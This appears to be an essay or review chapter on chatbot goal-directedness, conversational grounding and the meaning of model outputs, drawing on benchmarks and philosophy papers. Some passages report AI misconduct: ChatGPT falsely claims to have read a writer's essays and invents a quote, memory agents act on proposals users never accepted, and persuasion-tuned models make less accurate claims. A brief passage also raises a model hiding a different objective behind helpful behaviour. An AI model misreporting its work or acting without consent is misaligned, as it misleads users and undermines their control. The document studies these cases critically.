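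Cicero scored 25.8% on average over 40 online games, against 12.4% for its human opponents. It is tempting to credit its conversation for this. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether the talk had much to do with it. They asked human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took Cicero's from its logs. A suggestion $a$ from one player to another counted as persuasion if

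$$a\in A_{\text{final}}\quad\text{and}\quad a\notin A_{\text{intent}}$$

that is, if the recipient made the suggested move and hadn't been planning to. Cicero won 20 of 24 games. Yet it persuaded human players in only 10.9% of its attempts, while humans persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. Distrust probably explains part of the gap, since the players knew that a computer was in the game and usually worked out which powers it was playing.

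Another of their experiments avoids that problem, because only copies of Cicero took part. Although Cicero chose its words for their effect, copies that could discuss moves ended with only about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies that sent random messages from old games. The uncertainty ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so discussion may not have helped at all. By comparison, copies playing France ended with 2.8 more centres than copies playing Russia.

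### Talking a user through a repair

Cicero needed a separate planner, but in today's agents the language model itself usually plans what to say, using its instructions, its tools and the conversation.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on technical support. A customer's mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to get the customer to do it. A second language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. The agent succeeds only if the phone works at the end.

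Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine faults. Barres and colleagues checked that the phone stays broken until someone has carried out every fix, so an agent that gave up when its first suggestion didn't help would fail. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of its attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 49%. Both models date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would succeed. But they show that a language model can keep working on a problem through another party after several suggestions have failed to solve it.

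An agent can fail at such a task and still have the aim. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. In a related comparison, Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone directly. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by 25 for its o4-mini, so a good part of the difficulty lay in getting somebody else to act. In the ordinary setting, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

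The agents also had a manual with step-by-step procedures for common problems. When an agent moved on from airplane mode to the next item, it might have been responding to the customer's report or just following the order in the manual. A score based on whether the phone works doesn't show which. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, argues for also measuring how directly an agent reaches its result, including how much it backtracks in the conversation.

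The benchmark applies the stopping test through tasks the agent can't complete, where it should transfer the customer to a human. In doing so, the agent drops the impossible goal but keeps the customer's larger one, as in Cohen's example of the sold-out film. However, *InfoPO* (2026), which trains agents to seek information from users, lists ending the conversation too early among agents' common failures on this benchmark.

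The simulated customers in these tests cooperate in ways that people don't. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with mathematics and programming, and it scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. The score fell to 57.4% when the user was played by a model trained on what real users type. That model phrased its requests less directly and spread them over a more varied number of turns.

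### Changing a person's mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which opinion to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with statements of that opinion before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average.

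The models shifted people's views, often by around ten percentage points compared with a control group. In one study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so far, which added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the other, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points in the open models that they tested with both methods.

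This is probably the clearest pass on the effect test, since the software picked replies by their predicted influence on a particular hearer. The results also favour Cohen because selecting replies for success increased persuasion more than copying successful persuaders, which had little effect. But the gain was much smaller, 0.63 points on average, in models that already had a commercial developer's post-training. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

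It is harder to judge whether the models try again when they fail. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Perhaps the models switched arguments when one failed. But a conversation also has room for more facts, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. A fairer test would compare a live conversation with a scripted series of messages of the same length and with the same number of claims.

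Changing someone's opinion doesn't by itself show that a chatbot has an aim. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models instructed to steer people with models given no such instruction. If people move towards the views of a model that nobody told to persuade them, the change might be a side effect, just as students can pick up a teacher's accent.

### Acting on instructions

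In all of these experiments, someone other than the chatbot supplied the aim. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the opinion. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, the simulated user's instructions contain the goal, and the assistant, which has rules and tools, must serve that goal through conversation. A critic can therefore say that the system only carries out the intention of the user, the operator who wrote the prompt or the developer who chose the reward.

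Employees often carry out other people's intentions. Suppose a phone company tells Priya to persuade departing customers to stay. While she talks to Mr Hall, she intends him to keep his contract and picks her arguments accordingly, even though she doesn't care whether he stays and would stop trying if her manager cancelled the campaign. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the reason for her goal is that her employer wants it, and their definition applies wherever that reason came from. Her colleague Martin, by contrast, reads customers a statement the company wrote, and he could do so without knowing its purpose.

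The objection is strong against a system in Martin's position but weaker against one in Priya's. An operator who writes "help customers with their phones" doesn't intend for this particular customer to turn off airplane mode at 3:15. The customer doesn't intend it either, or they wouldn't have needed to call. So if anything intends it, the agent does.

The agent still differs from Priya, who took the job for her own reasons, such as paying rent, and can weigh the instruction against other things she wants. The agent's aim may also vanish if the operator deletes a line from its prompt. That isn't decisive by itself, since a forgetful person can rely on a note to act on an intention. A better test would remove the reason for the instruction but leave the instruction in place. If Mr Hall says he is emigrating to a country where the company has no network, Priya will see that there is no point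 in persuading him, even though nobody has cancelled her orders. An agent that also stopped, and perhaps helped him close the account, would be following the purpose of its instruction rather than just its wording. None of the experiments above included this test.

Some designers write a system's aims out explicitly. *Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) extends the older scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions to chatbots built on language models. It adds guidelines for how the system should act and a purpose, set by the developers, that determines which desires the system can have. In the paper's example, a medical assistant's purpose is to promote patients' well-being. It has the belief that a caller's test results show a serious condition, and the desires to keep him informed and to spare him distress. It forms the intention to have the doctor give him the news. When he asks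 whether it's serious, the assistant tells him that the doctor will explain and offers him an appointment.

The caller wanted an answer and got an appointment, so the assistant isn't simply carrying out the user's intention. But its purpose and guidelines come from the developer, and in many of the designs that Walker and colleagues describe, all these parts are passages in a prompt. Eva's logic enforces its goals, whereas a language model given a goal in a prompt may or may not act on it, even if the prompt calls it an "intention". Walker and colleagues offer a way to describe and design such systems, and acknowledge that experiments are still needed to show what difference the parts make.

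When a chatbot's aims come from a reward, the developer may not get the aim she wanted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable. A system with some other objective may be helpful because being helpful serves that objective. This would be bad for the developer, but the system wouldn't just be carrying out someone else's intention.

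### Trying again out of habit

A sceptic might accept that chatbots try again when they fail but deny that this means much. People online and customer support scripts often repeat questions, so a network trained on text will learn to do the same.

Naous and colleagues provide good evidence that a language model can pursue an aim in conversation. They took a plain text predictor with 8 billion weights and trained it further on 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT, to predict the human side only. Its input included a summary of what the person wanted. They then tested whether the model would keep to its request when the assistant changed the subject. In one example, the simulated user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments. The trained model kept to its original request in 95% of 2,000 such cases. GPT-4o, a post-trained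 assistant told to play a user, did so in 71%.

The trained model was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them. It scored 64 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, while the post-trained assistants scored between 1 and 15. Naous and colleagues suspect that assistants accept diversions because their training favours pleasing the other party.

This result challenges Cohen's view that learning from transcripts left persistence out, because imitation made a model more persistent than training as an assistant did. But the model learned when people leave, and people leave because they are satisfied, bored or fed up. Matching them isn't the same as stopping because the aim has been met. Cohen also requires trying another means, which a model can stick to a request without doing. People often just repeat what they said, so much human persistence doesn't meet this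 requirement either. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses for comparison, a third of the users' turns only repeated information they had already given.

A prompt can also teach the habit. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, built an agent on GPT-4 that fetches keys and gems in a small grid world. Eleven of their 55 test instructions were impossible to carry out. If someone asks for a green key and there isn't one, the agent should say so and offer the yellow or the red key. The missing green key is one of 14 worked examples in the prompt; otherwise, offering another key would be a sensible way to pass the stopping test.

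Priya probably learned to persist by watching colleagues and being told off, and her persistence still counts, so learning a habit from others doesn't make it empty. What matters is what controls the next attempt. In *τ²-Bench*, whether a repair works depends on the state of the simulated phone, and the faults can be combined into 2,285 tasks. An agent that recited the usual suggestions without using the customer's answers might fix the easy cases, but it would struggle with long combinations of faults. A sharper test would vary the reason for a failure, because a customer who couldn't find the setting needs clearer directions, while one who changed it without result needs a different repair.

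Developers also no longer train chatbots on text alone. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents with rewards in multi-turn conversations with users, so an agent can become more likely to try again after a failure because doing so has worked before.

### Which tests do they pass?

| System | Effect | Retry | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text predictor | Only by continuing the words of someone whose aim is in the text | Likewise | Follows the pattern of the text |
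| Post-trained assistant | Yes, if someone tells it what effect to have | Uncertain, and some accept a change of subject too easily | Little evidence, since the user normally ends the conversation |
| Agent with tools and a task | Yes | Yes, if it can learn from the user whether the last attempt worked | Sometimes, but may stop too early |

Cohen's factual claim about neural chatbots is therefore no longer true of all of them. It is most clearly false of agents that have a stated task and can check the result through the user's answers. It still describes a model that only predicts text fairly well.

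Stopping is the weakest of the three, and it matters more to Cohen's theory than it may seem. Psychologists measure persistence partly by how long people work on anagrams, some of which have no solution. Someone who never gives up on an impossible anagram is persistent but hasn't recognized that it can't be solved. An agent that stops at the wrong moment either has a false belief about its progress or never had a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. The benchmarks record that the conversation ended too soon, but not which of these was the reason.

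## Do chatbots and their users build common ground?

An agent that talks a customer through a phone repair may have an aim, by the tests above, without knowing whether the customer understood its instructions. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues put that understanding at the centre of their account of conversation. In their view, dialogue is something people do together, like playing a duet, and no one can contribute to it alone.

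Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, compare a contribution to a handshake. Ann can't shake hands with Bob unless he does his part, and pumping his hand while he is unconscious doesn't count. Similarly, saying "She's leaving" isn't enough for Ann to tell Bob that Connie is leaving her job. He may mishear it as "She's sleeping" or think that Connie is leaving her husband.

### "How much does Norman get off?"

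Clark and Schaefer show how this works with an exchange from a recorded conversation. One man begins "is it", breaks off, and asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", so he asks again. The partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday", and the first man says "m" and lets him go on.

It is hard to say when the first man succeeded in asking his question. His first attempt failed because his partner didn't catch it. The partner probably understood the repeat, but the first man couldn't know that until he heard "oh". By saying "oh", the partner only claimed to understand, and he didn't show how he had understood the question until he answered it. If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have shown that he thought the question was about pay. The first man had a chance to object to the answer and didn't, so by the end of it both could assume that the partner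 had understood the question.

Clark and Schaefer call the first utterance the presentation, and everything from "pardon" to "oh" the acceptance. The repeated question is a repair made during the acceptance. A contribution needs both phases and is complete when both people believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes".

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. In an example from *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), one person reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", and the other repeats it and waits for a "yes". In gossip, a nod is enough. Acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn and continued attention all count as evidence. If acknowledgements were the only evidence, the process might never end, because each "uh huh" is another utterance that someone would have to accept.

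Cohen's test depends on a speaker's aims rather than on signs that the listener has heard or understood. A campaigner who pushes leaflets through letterboxes has an aim and may be very persistent, but she never learns how anyone understood them. The neighbour at the bus stop who only grunts at a remark about the rain was awkward for Cohen's theory because he has hardly any aim. He fits easily into Clark's account, since the grunt shows that he heard.

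Clark's account does involve intentions, though. In a footnote, Clark and Schaefer define a signal as an act by which a speaker means something in Grice's sense. On a strict reading, a system without communicative intentions can't present an utterance, let alone have it accepted. But researchers can observe whether a system gives, requests and uses evidence of understanding without first settling whether it means anything.

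### Answering where people would ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared what people and a language model wrote at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a role and the preceding conversation, and it wrote a message in reply. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages.

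In one lesson, a student says she leads her class and compares the position to a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated her and told her that it was a big responsibility. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the three acts that Shaikh and colleagues counted:

| | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement only | Clarifying question |
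|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, people | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Emotional support, GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Teaching, people | 12.0% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Teaching, GPT-3.5 | 11.6% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, people | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0% |

The overall figure makes the gap look more uniform than it is. GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as people did when it played a teacher. An acknowledgement counted only if the message contained nothing else, so "I understand" followed by advice didn't count. On Clark's account, a direct answer is also evidence of understanding. The shortage of clarifying questions is harder to dismiss, although people didn't ask many either.

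Timing matters as well as frequency, because a supporter who asks a question after every sentence is exhausting. Shaikh and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen):

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two writers agree on whether a message should contain a given act, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For follow-up questions in emotional support, the kappa between GPT-3.5 and the human supporters was 0.12, compared with 0.36 between people. When the prompt told the model to ask more follow-up questions, it asked them in 42% of its messages, far more often than people did, and the kappa rose to 0.26.

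GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and most people don't ask a chatbot to stand in for somebody else's therapist. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead compares logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to a collection in which a person played the assistant. Its best-known finding is that the models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, while their users did so in 6%.

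The human assistants also did so in only 2% of turns, so the models weren't unusually reluctant to ask. But people corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a human assistant. The models also gave more than people had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern is consistent with models guessing what users mean and leaving them to find out whether the guess was right.

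Trouble also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of opening messages already signalled a failure of understanding, typically because the user was retrying an earlier request. After a message like that, the chance that the next one would signal another failure was 30%. (Some requests may simply be hard to get across, which would produce the same pattern.)

From the same logs they built a test of 1,740 opening requests, some of which call for a question before an answer. The models they tried averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time on requests that needed no question and 2% of the time on the others. The test is somewhat strict, since it requires a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of causes would satisfy many people. A small Llama model reached 54% when software predicted from the request what kind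 of trouble was likely and prompted the model to ask.

### A problem told in instalments

People often don't give all the details at once, and a chatbot's guesses do the most harm when they don't. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a second model, playing the user, reveal no more than one piece per turn. They ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

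In one problem, Jay is making snowballs. The user asks how long until he is ready, then adds that he is fighting his sister, makes 20 an hour and wants 60. A model that answers now will say three hours. Then the user mentions that 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model should have waited or asked whether there was anything else.

Performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. Models given all the pieces in a single message did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to compare good runs with bad ones. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success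 varied much more from run to run. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Forgetting explains only part of this. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77 when the user repeated everything in a last message, but it was 93 when the user gave the full instruction at the start. The last message gave the model every fact, but its own earlier answers were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too much on those answers, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) examines how much they contribute to the problem. In Clark's terms, the model treats its own guess as something the user has accepted.

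The design of the simulated user is partly responsible for the models' poor results. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, whereas a person who saw "three hours" would probably say "wait, some of them melt". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued that people in a conversation share responsibility for understanding each utterance, but the simulated user was not set up to do its part. In other ways the simulation made the task easier for the models, because the user never changed its mind and always supplied enough information in the end.

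Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that in a repeat of the test by Laban's team, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after that repeat.

### Agreed, or only proposed

A chatbot must also be able to use common ground later in a conversation. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, January 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can follow references back to it. Its 400 questions are about recorded dialogues in which two people explored a set of rooms or compared two slightly different pictures. The model answers as one of the two people. To say what colour the sofa was "in the second house that I visited", it has to follow the other person's route, but if the question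 says "you" instead of "I", it has to follow its own. Some of the facts were implied rather than stated. For example, someone who asks whether you can see a pink towel in your bathroom implies that they have seen a bathroom with one.

With the whole dialogue in its input, the best model got 58% right on its best type of question, and no model got more than 40% right on questions about unstated facts. People who checked the questions scored 87.5%. Replacing the dialogue with a summary usually lowered scores. On questions about where things were in the rooms, one Llama model scored 46% with the whole dialogue, 34% with a summary, and 8% when software retrieved only the passages that seemed relevant. All the models were small or medium-sized open models, well below the level of the best models of 2026.

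The models in this test read a finished conversation between other people. Clark's theory predicts that people who work out a description together understand it better than someone who only overhears them, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list this among the predictions that experiments have confirmed. So the test probably measures how well a model understands a conversation it overhears, and a model that had helped to build the common ground might do better.

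*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the partner's position. It studies personal agents that keep notes on their users between conversations. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches, and one user says yes while another changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and check with the second. If its memory system has noted "declines sales pitches" for both, it has lost the record of which user agreed.

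Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios like this and placed them in histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. An agent scored a point only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. None of the 24 combinations of model and memory scored above 23%, while choosing at random between acting and asking would score 25% on average.

Compressing the history into notes can't be the whole problem, because no agent scored above 14% even with the entire history. Not every failure was dangerous, since an agent that always asks scores zero on this measure without doing any harm. More worryingly, agents sometimes carried out proposals that the user had ignored. Alibaba's Qwen model with one memory system did so 26% of the time, and 53% when Chen and colleagues also showed it the text of the proposals. When they gave Qwen the proposals and a record of which ones the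 user had accepted, its score rose from 9% to 34%. That is still poor, and the models tested were their makers' cheaper versions. But an add-on that records what the user has accepted, and checks that record before any consequential action, improved the agents' behaviour without retraining them.

### "Just chat about anything"

Common ground includes knowing what kind of conversation you are in. Even strangers chatting at a bus stop know that they are passing the time, so they know what they can bring up. The testers of chatbots built to talk on any topic took that knowledge away by telling people to talk about whatever they liked. They assumed this would make the conversation as open as possible.

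Doğruöz and Skantze (2021), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, sorted 50 test conversations with Google's Meena using a list of 39 kinds of conversation that other researchers had drawn from students' diaries. The list includes gossip, making plans, breaking bad news and asking a favour. Both annotators classed 44 of the 50 as small talk. Doğruöz and Skantze call this the open-domain paradox, because removing every restriction left people with very little to talk about.

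Google also connected its employees at random and told them to chat about anything, and 49 of 50 of these conversations were small talk, like the ones with Meena. Two people who didn't know why they were talking did no better than a person and a chatbot, so Meena's limitations were probably not the cause.

Doğruöz and Skantze also had a tester pursue 16 particular kinds of conversation, first with Facebook's Blender and then with a person who hadn't been told which kind to expect. Judges rated the conversation with the person as more coherent for all 16 kinds, with the smallest gap for persuasion. So Blender did badly even when the tester had a definite purpose. However, the test used a model from 2020, with only one tester and one human partner.

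### A habit or a missing situation

Chatbots may presume common ground because their developers reward them for giving a complete answer in one reply, in which case different training could change that. Training will help less if the cause is that chatbots share no situation with the user.

A 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues provides direct evidence for the training explanation. They put Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, through the two usual stages of post-training and tested it as training progressed. Its agreement with people about when to ask or acknowledge didn't change while it learned from example responses, but fell for all three acts while it learned from preferences between pairs of responses. The preference data may explain the fall, since 13.8% of the responses marked as better contained a question, compared with 18.4% of those marked as worse. Someone comparing two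 replies to a single message will often prefer the one that answers right away, even though a question might have saved three messages later.

The preference stage made Mistral's follow-up questions rarer, but it raised acknowledgements from 12% of messages to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. It also made the model worse at timing them.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried to train the habit out. They first gave small models examples of putting off an answer or asking for a missing detail, but the models then kept doing this even after they had all the facts. In a second stage, one copy of each model saw the whole problem in a single message, another copy got it in pieces, and training pulled the second copy's final answer towards the first's. On school mathematics, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap that Laban and colleagues had found, in models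 with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models must already have been capable of the lost performance, since no stronger model had taught them to solve the problems. But the missing facts always arrived in the end, so the models didn't have to decide when a user had finished.

The argument for a missing situation rests mainly on the open-domain paradox, where people made the same small talk as the chatbot once they had lost the usual reasons for talking. A missing situation doesn't explain the 2023 results very well, because the supporters and teachers in those conversations were also typing to someone they couldn't see, and GPT-3.5 was given the same text.

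Models don't talk like people even when they are given a shared task. In the game used in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), two players each have three pictures and must find out which ones they share. People averaged 16.6 points out of 18, in 74 turns of about five words each. Pairs of GPT-4.1 models averaged 15.0, in 15 turns of about 54 words. People described a little, waited for a reaction before going on, and needed fewer words as the rounds went by, while the models gave full descriptions. The models had to take strict turns and fill in a form each time, which probably encouraged long messages. A prompt that asked for more targeted talk brought them closer to the human pattern.

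So chatbots' failure to ask questions looks mostly like a habit. A shared situation instead affects how much people can leave unsaid. One of the real requests in the 2025 collection reads "I need to remove a heart". A colleague at the next desk could see whether the heart was in a drawing, a dating app or a dissecting tray, and would help without having to ask. A well-trained chatbot that has only the text can ask, but the user then has to type the answer.

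## Do a chatbot's words have meaning if nothing intends them?

When someone asks for help to "remove a heart", what she has in mind seems to determine which kind of heart she means. A chatbot might answer, "Click on the heart and press Delete." If nothing in the chatbot has any kind of heart in mind, it is less obvious what determines the meaning of "heart" in its reply, or whether the word has a meaning there at all.

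People who call a chatbot's talk meaningless may be denying that its sentences have meanings and so can be true or false, that the system means anything by them, or that the system takes part in the conversation.

Suppose a woman is alone with a Swahili grammar book. She can tell the nouns from the verbs but doesn't know what any of them mean. She reads out "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog is barking, while the dog is asleep. The sentence is false, but she doesn't mean that the dog is barking, since she doesn't know the sentence is about dogs, and she isn't in a conversation with anyone.

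The Swahili sentence comes from Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, where he uses it to make a similar point. He thinks that Bender and her colleagues, in their paper on stochastic parrots, were wrong to infer from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning of its own.

The example doesn't settle the question for chatbots, though, because the woman does intend to read out a sentence of Swahili. Much of the dispute is about whether words need at least a minimal intention like this to have meaning.

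### Sita, the bat and the red glasses

Intentionalism about meaning is the view that what words mean on an occasion depends on the intentions of whoever uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye combine this view with the claim that language models have no suitable intentions, and conclude that everything the models write is literally meaningless.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she nevertheless said something false. If so, the word meant what Sita had in mind, even though all her hearers had good reason to understand it differently.

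In another version, Sita can tell that the thing is one kind of bat or the other, but not which. It would then be odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window, which suggests that a speaker must normally have one meaning in mind. They allow an exception for someone who only passes on what she overheard, because the first speaker's intention then determines the meaning.

Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers probably picture Maya in her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight and needs the red glasses to recognise people, the second sentence may well be about Sita. Each woman could also be wearing the other's glasses, so there are four readings even if the pronouns refer only to these two women. A speaker's intention would settle which reading is correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if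 a language model writes these sentences without such an intention, there is no fact about what the sentences express, so they are meaningless.

That last step is too quick. A sentence with four possible readings differs from a sentence with none, because something other than the model's intention has already ruled out nearly every other reading. It can't be about a train timetable, for example. While discussing "tall", which may mean tall for a five-year-old or for an adult, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a passing exception for words that take their interpretation from the user's prompt. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a prompt, so this exception could cover a great deal.

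They therefore offer a more general argument. A string of letters means nothing in itself, and people could have used it to mean anything. Conventions narrow this down, but many sets of conventions are possible, and something has to determine which set applies. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be speaking British English and mean part of a car, or Canadian English and mean footwear. Her intention determines which variety she is speaking. On this argument, the output of a model without intentions would not have even the four readings, because nothing would make it English rather than some other possible language with the same spellings.

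According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the intention behind a speaker's words can be implicit. It consists in how her concepts lead to her words, so she doesn't have to think about conventions while she talks. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal by "bat" if the animal concept leads her to say it.

They argue that language models lack even this. Tokens often don't match words, and software encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The model trains only to predict tokens, so if it had an implicit intention, it would be an intention to predict the next one. (This describes pretraining better than the later training by reward.)

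The claim about vectors is true only of the network's first step. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) explains that the network then recomputes each token's vector using the surrounding text, so "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" gets a different vector from "racket" near "din" and "banging". The paper cites experiments in which language models separated word senses this way. A model about to write "bat" in an answer about flying mammals could therefore be in a different state from one about to write it in an answer about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that either state is a concept of a bat, because the network has processed only text, but they would then be relying on Bender and Koller's argument.

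### Meaning supplied by the reader

Anyone who holds that chatbots' outputs mean nothing has to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant hasn't said anything, but a passer-by who reads English will see a sentence there. She will take "bat" to mean the animal or the sports equipment, whichever comes to mind. In effect she is pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and she gets "ersatz meaning" from it.

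The pretence can be useful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. If "bat" meant sports equipment, the answer would be false and irrelevant, so the user takes it to mean the animal and learns something true. On this account, she chooses the reading most likely to teach her something rather than working out what the chatbot meant.

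This explains fairly well how a reader settles on one reading, but not why that reading is so often true. If an ant's trail stated a fact about bats, it would do so by luck. The chatbot's answer is no accident, because the network learned from people writing about bats and would probably have written something else if bats couldn't fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and point out that tree rings also carry reliable information without being sentences. But that would make tree rings a better comparison than the ant's trail, and tree rings, unlike the chatbot's answer, aren't in English.

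### The essays that ChatGPT had not read

Stone and Stojnić begin with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them, as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the piece "stunning". Later she asked whether it was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It insisted that it was reading every word, and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. It then apologised and said that it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had trouble with Substack, though it hadn't read the Medium pieces either.

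Most people would say that ChatGPT's statements were false, which they could be only if they had meaning. Stone and Stojnić point out that developers' vocabulary relies on the same assumption. Developers fault a chatbot for "hallucinating" a source because its better answers do refer to real ones, and they can't call a model honest or dishonest unless what it writes can be true or false. Someone can therefore accept that a chatbot's words have meaning without endorsing the chatbot, and its critics may need to accept this more than its admirers do, since they can't otherwise call its statements false.

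Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer this by describing hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". A reader who supplies that interpretation and relies on it can go wrong, as a walker can by following a signpost that the wind has turned. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, which doesn't refute it. Their more serious worry is that the same reasoning would make much human speech an illusion of meaning too.

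### A stopped watch and a slip of the tongue

They set out the problem as three statements that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has a communicative intention.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. In a recent book, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full-blown cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think the third is probably true, partly for reasons like Cohen's. They see no clear sign of commitment to an outcome in a network trained to maximise a score for its text.

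They argue for this with an example about people. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor's words had a meaning that didn't depend on what he had in mind.

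In a clearer case, a contestant in a trivia quiz means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae and says "rats" by mistake. She didn't intend to use the word "rats" at all, but it still meant rats, so she loses the point even if everyone can tell she knows the answer.

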